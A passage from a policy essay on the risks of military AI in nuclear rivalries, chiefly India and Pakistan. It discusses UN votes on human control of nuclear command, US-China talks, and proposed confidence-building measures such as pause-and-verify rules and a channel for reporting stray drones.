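Nobody has measured whether AI adds more danger on India's border with Pakistan or on its border with China, but it could be measured roughly. According to Saalman, official Indian statements on military AI are largely about securing the borders, often with uncrewed systems. If India flies similar drones along both borders, researchers could compare how Pakistan and China respond when one strays across. If China consistently responded more calmly, that would suggest that the age of the rivalry is not what makes such incidents dangerous.

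India's rivalries with Pakistan and China also allow a test of Horowitz's theory. India is stronger than Pakistan and weaker than China, so it should be more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a Pakistani attack than a Chinese one. If the theory is right, Indian planners should find automation more attractive against China, even though the two rivalries are equally old.

The Korean peninsula is a less useful check because nearly all the suspected causes are present there. North Korea is the newest nuclear power, its arsenal is small and exposed, the United States is far stronger, and the capital of South Korea, a US ally, is only about 50 kilometres from the border. If AI proved especially dangerous in Korea, we could not tell which of these conditions was responsible.

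North Korea offers some evidence about the temptation to automate nuclear retaliation. Under a law it passed in 2022, if an attack endangers its nuclear command, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The law doesn't mention AI or say that a machine would launch the missiles, but it fits Horowitz's view that vulnerable states find automatic retaliation attractive. The Soviet Union also feared losing its leadership when it built the Dead Hand system. North Korea passed its law 16 years after its first nuclear test, while the Soviet Union put Dead Hand into service in the 1980s, more than 30 years after its own. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a state can be tempted to automate retaliation however long it has had nuclear weapons.

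## Could agreements on AI make up for missing experience?

The American–Soviet hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the rules for warships followed years of mock attacks at sea. If such agreements always require a dangerous incident first, India and Pakistan will have no useful rules on AI until a software error nearly starts a war. But they have made at least one agreement without such an incident in their own region. In 1988, ten years before their nuclear tests, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Nobody had bombed a reactor in South Asia, but both governments had seen Israel bomb Iraq's in 1981 and could learn from that.

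That promise forbids one act, and officers need no special judgement to obey it. A rule about stray drones or doubtful alarms is harder to follow, because officers have to recognise the situation, reach the right person and decide whether to believe the answer. An agreement can set out those steps in advance, but officers can't learn from it how their own software fails, which is the other kind of experience they lack.

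### Where the four governments stand

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly's non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this. The Assembly voted the same day on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The table combines the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* with *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

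| | AI in nuclear command | Military AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Abstained | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| Iran | Not against | Abstained | Abstained |
| All states (for–against–abstained) | 118–9–44 | 167–5–5 | 164–6–7 |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the first resolution. Pakistan said the text ignored dangers outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and how much they disclose about them. A government that deliberately keeps its red lines vague also has an obvious reason to dislike a request to publish more.

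India seems to accept the resolution's principle, even though it abstained. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) compares the resolution with a statement India made in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. Both state that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. Khan writes in a commentary for APLN that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines make those decisions.

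India and Pakistan disagree more about conventional weapons, and their positions are what one would expect from their relative strength. Pakistan, the weaker side, wants legally binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons. India says existing humanitarian law is enough, and prefers flexible norms that leave its technological options open.

Israel's three votes against are harder to interpret. Its policy of nuclear ambiguity gives it a reason to avoid any pledge about how it would launch weapons that it doesn't admit to having. But it could endorse human control as a rule for any country that has such weapons, and the text it voted against came close to stating that rule. Iran would give up nothing by making a pledge, and the pledge would reassure nobody, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

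Progress at the United Nations is slow. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN meeting on military AI in general, an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. In November, separate talks produced a commitment to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Resistance from the United States and Russia weakened the deal, and it left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the parties' conference (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

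### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No AI-driven nuclear crisis had forced them to agree, and the two countries had few other shared rules about nuclear signals. This is the best recent evidence that rivals can agree on a principle early.

The 2024 statement was also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack would not violate it. The UN resolution covers the whole system that informs launch decisions, including early warning and communications. Thirteen months after the statement, the United States voted against it and China abstained. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command.

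Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have since produced more detailed ideas, which The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reported in September. The newspaper attributes most of them to Jiang, a participant from Fudan University in Shanghai. He would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use by itself or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries most that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

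Jiang's last proposal, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", may be the most useful, because two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different systems. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that some states may mean a "human in the loop", who has to approve an action, and others a "human on the loop", who supervises and can step in. A government could also claim human control over a machine that would launch unless an officer stopped it within 40 seconds.

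Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted the proposals, and both governments still fear that restraint would help the other. Moving from a one-sentence principle to an unofficial list of ways to apply it took 22 months. India and Pakistan have not yet agreed on such a principle.

### What each measure would do in an incident

Khan suggests that India and Pakistan start with that pledge. In a crisis, it would remove one fear, that the other side's computers might launch missiles by themselves. That fear is not very pressing now, because both countries are thought to keep many warheads apart from their missiles. The pledge would therefore be easy to make but would change little. It would matter more if either country began to keep missiles ready to fire.

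She also proposes "pause-and-verify" rules, under which automated air defences would need a second confirmation before widening their list of targets during an unclear alert. A battery could still shoot at the drone in front of it, but the software couldn't engage other aircraft or the drone's launch site until someone had checked. During a one-minute pause, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres, a distance defenders can usually accept, but a BrahMos missile covers about 50 kilometres, so a rule that delayed every shot would be useless against it.

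The rule also has to specify what a crew should do when it can't reach its commanders. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile, could not get through to its commanders and fired anyway. All 176 people on board died. A crew that must confirm a target but can't reach anyone will fall back on its own judgement, or on the software's output, unless the rule requires it to hold fire.

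Restraint in cyber operations would help when a communications link fails. Suppose Pakistan's headquarters loses contact with a missile base. If Pakistani officers believe India has agreed to leave such networks alone, and has kept its word, they are more likely to suspect a broken cable than an attack. Khan wants an informal understanding that also covers civilian and military networks near nuclear command. This understanding would be harder to write than the 1988 pledge, because a list of sensitive networks would show hackers what to target, so the two sides would have to describe the networks by type. Spying is another difficulty, because an intruder who can read a network's traffic can often disable it as well.

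The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for rules on machines that act without orders. A version for uncrewed aircraft could set minimum distances from the border and from nuclear-capable air bases, forbid mock attacks on radars, and require a drone that has lost contact with its operator to broadcast an agreed signal. American and Soviet naval officers also met every year to review recent incidents. For rivals with little experience, such meetings might be more useful than the rules, because officers would learn before a crisis how the other side's equipment can go wrong.

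### One stray drone, with and without a channel

Khan's most specific idea is a channel for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for working out whose drone crossed the border and why. Suppose an unarmed Indian surveillance drone loses its radio link at 2 a.m. during a crisis. Its software is set to fly it home, but jamming has corrupted its position data, so it heads west into Pakistan. Pakistani software labels it a radar-hunting attack drone with 90 percent confidence, and it is heading toward an air base 20 minutes away.

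| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2:04 | Pakistani officers know only what the software reports | An Indian duty officer gives the drone's type and last position and says it should hold its height and heading |
| 2:08 | A crew shoots it down | The radar track matches, and a crew shoots it down |
| 2:15 | Officers wonder whether a swarm will follow, as in May 2025 | Officers keep watching but prepare no reply |
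| 2:40 | Pakistan strikes the suspected control station in India | India confirms that no other drone is missing |
| 3:00 | India, unaware that its drone crossed, sees an unprovoked attack | Both sides wait for daylight to examine the wreck |

The channel works here because Pakistan risks little by believing India. Pakistan shoots the drone down whether or not it believes India, and if India is lying, Pakistan can still order a counterstrike an hour later. The same call about a ballistic missile would come too late and require far more trust.

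It also works because India knew it had lost a drone. Suppose that in a crisis 30 percent of such crossings are deliberate attacks, that India explains 80 percent of true accidents in time, and that attackers fake a convincing explanation in 10 percent of cases. An explanation then lowers the chance of an attack from 30 to 5 percent, and silence raises it to 66 percent. Both are weaker evidence when people supervise their drones less closely. If the drones fly so independently that operators notice and explain only 40 percent of accidents, an explanation lowers the chance to 10 percent and silence raises it to only 39 percent. A Pakistani commander who still treated silence as near-proof of an attack would often be wrong.

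Mass raids like those of May 2025 would also limit the channel's usefulness, because no duty officer could discuss hundreds of drones one by one. The channel would be most useful in the first days of a crisis, before the raids begin.

### Would either side keep to it?

Nobody can verify compliance with a pledge about software. India will not let Pakistani experts read the code in its command posts, and even if it did, an engineer could change the code after they left. The 1988 pledge has no verification either, and neither country has attacked a declared site, but an attack on a reactor would be obvious, while a change in launch software would not. Keeping warheads and missiles in separate buildings offers better protection, because no program can fire a warhead that isn't on its missile, and moving it there takes many people and some time. A promise to keep them apart would therefore do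 more to reassure India and Pakistan about automated launch than a promise about AI, though it too would be hard to check from outside.

Software also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a rule about "neural networks" or "large models" would probably become outdated. The 2005 agreement on missile tests has aged badly because it covers only ballistic missiles. The rules for warships have aged better because they describe what a captain may not do, whatever ship he commands. A minimum distance for drones would likewise still apply after their software changed.

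A more serious obstacle is that both sides may prefer the confusion. India has better drones and sensors and has less to gain from limits on them, which fits its preference for flexible norms. But a channel would not limit any weapons, and a country that flies more drones will lose more of them and have more to explain. Pakistan has a different reason to hesitate, because a government that uses drones so that it can deny their use will not welcome a channel through which the other side can ask about them. In May 2025 it denied drone raids that it appears to have launched. With a working channel, a Pakistani officer would have had to admit the raids, lie directly to his Indian counterpart or refuse to answer.

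The existing hotlines also have a poor record, although the two armies did use theirs to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. One reason may be that nothing clearly obliged India to call after an accident like the stray BrahMos of 2022. If India and Pakistan had each promised to report a lost drone within ten minutes, a missed call would be a breach of the agreement rather than just a discourtesy. Regular calls about harmless strays in quiet months would also let officers learn whether the other side's explanations are accurate, which is the experience they now lack. Routine reporting of this kind seems more promising than another hotline kept for emergencies.

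Even so, the governments have to want an agreement. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution supporting confidence-building measures between neighbours, and Pakistan spoke in favour of it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists it among the texts that passed without a vote. Because no one objects to such measures in general, support for them is a poor guide to which governments would answer a call from a rival.

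Israel and Iran could use very little of this. They have no direct line, and a message sent through Oman or Moscow would arrive long after the drone had. Iranian drones that appeared to be attacking Israel have mostly been doing so, so mistaken identity is a smaller problem there than deliberate attack. Each country could still adopt pause-and-verify rules without the other's consent, and Iran has its own reasons to do so after mistakenly shooting down an airliner in 2020. Su and colleagues recommend near-term goals that are concrete and easy to achieve, and an internal rule is about the only such goal available to Israel and Iran.
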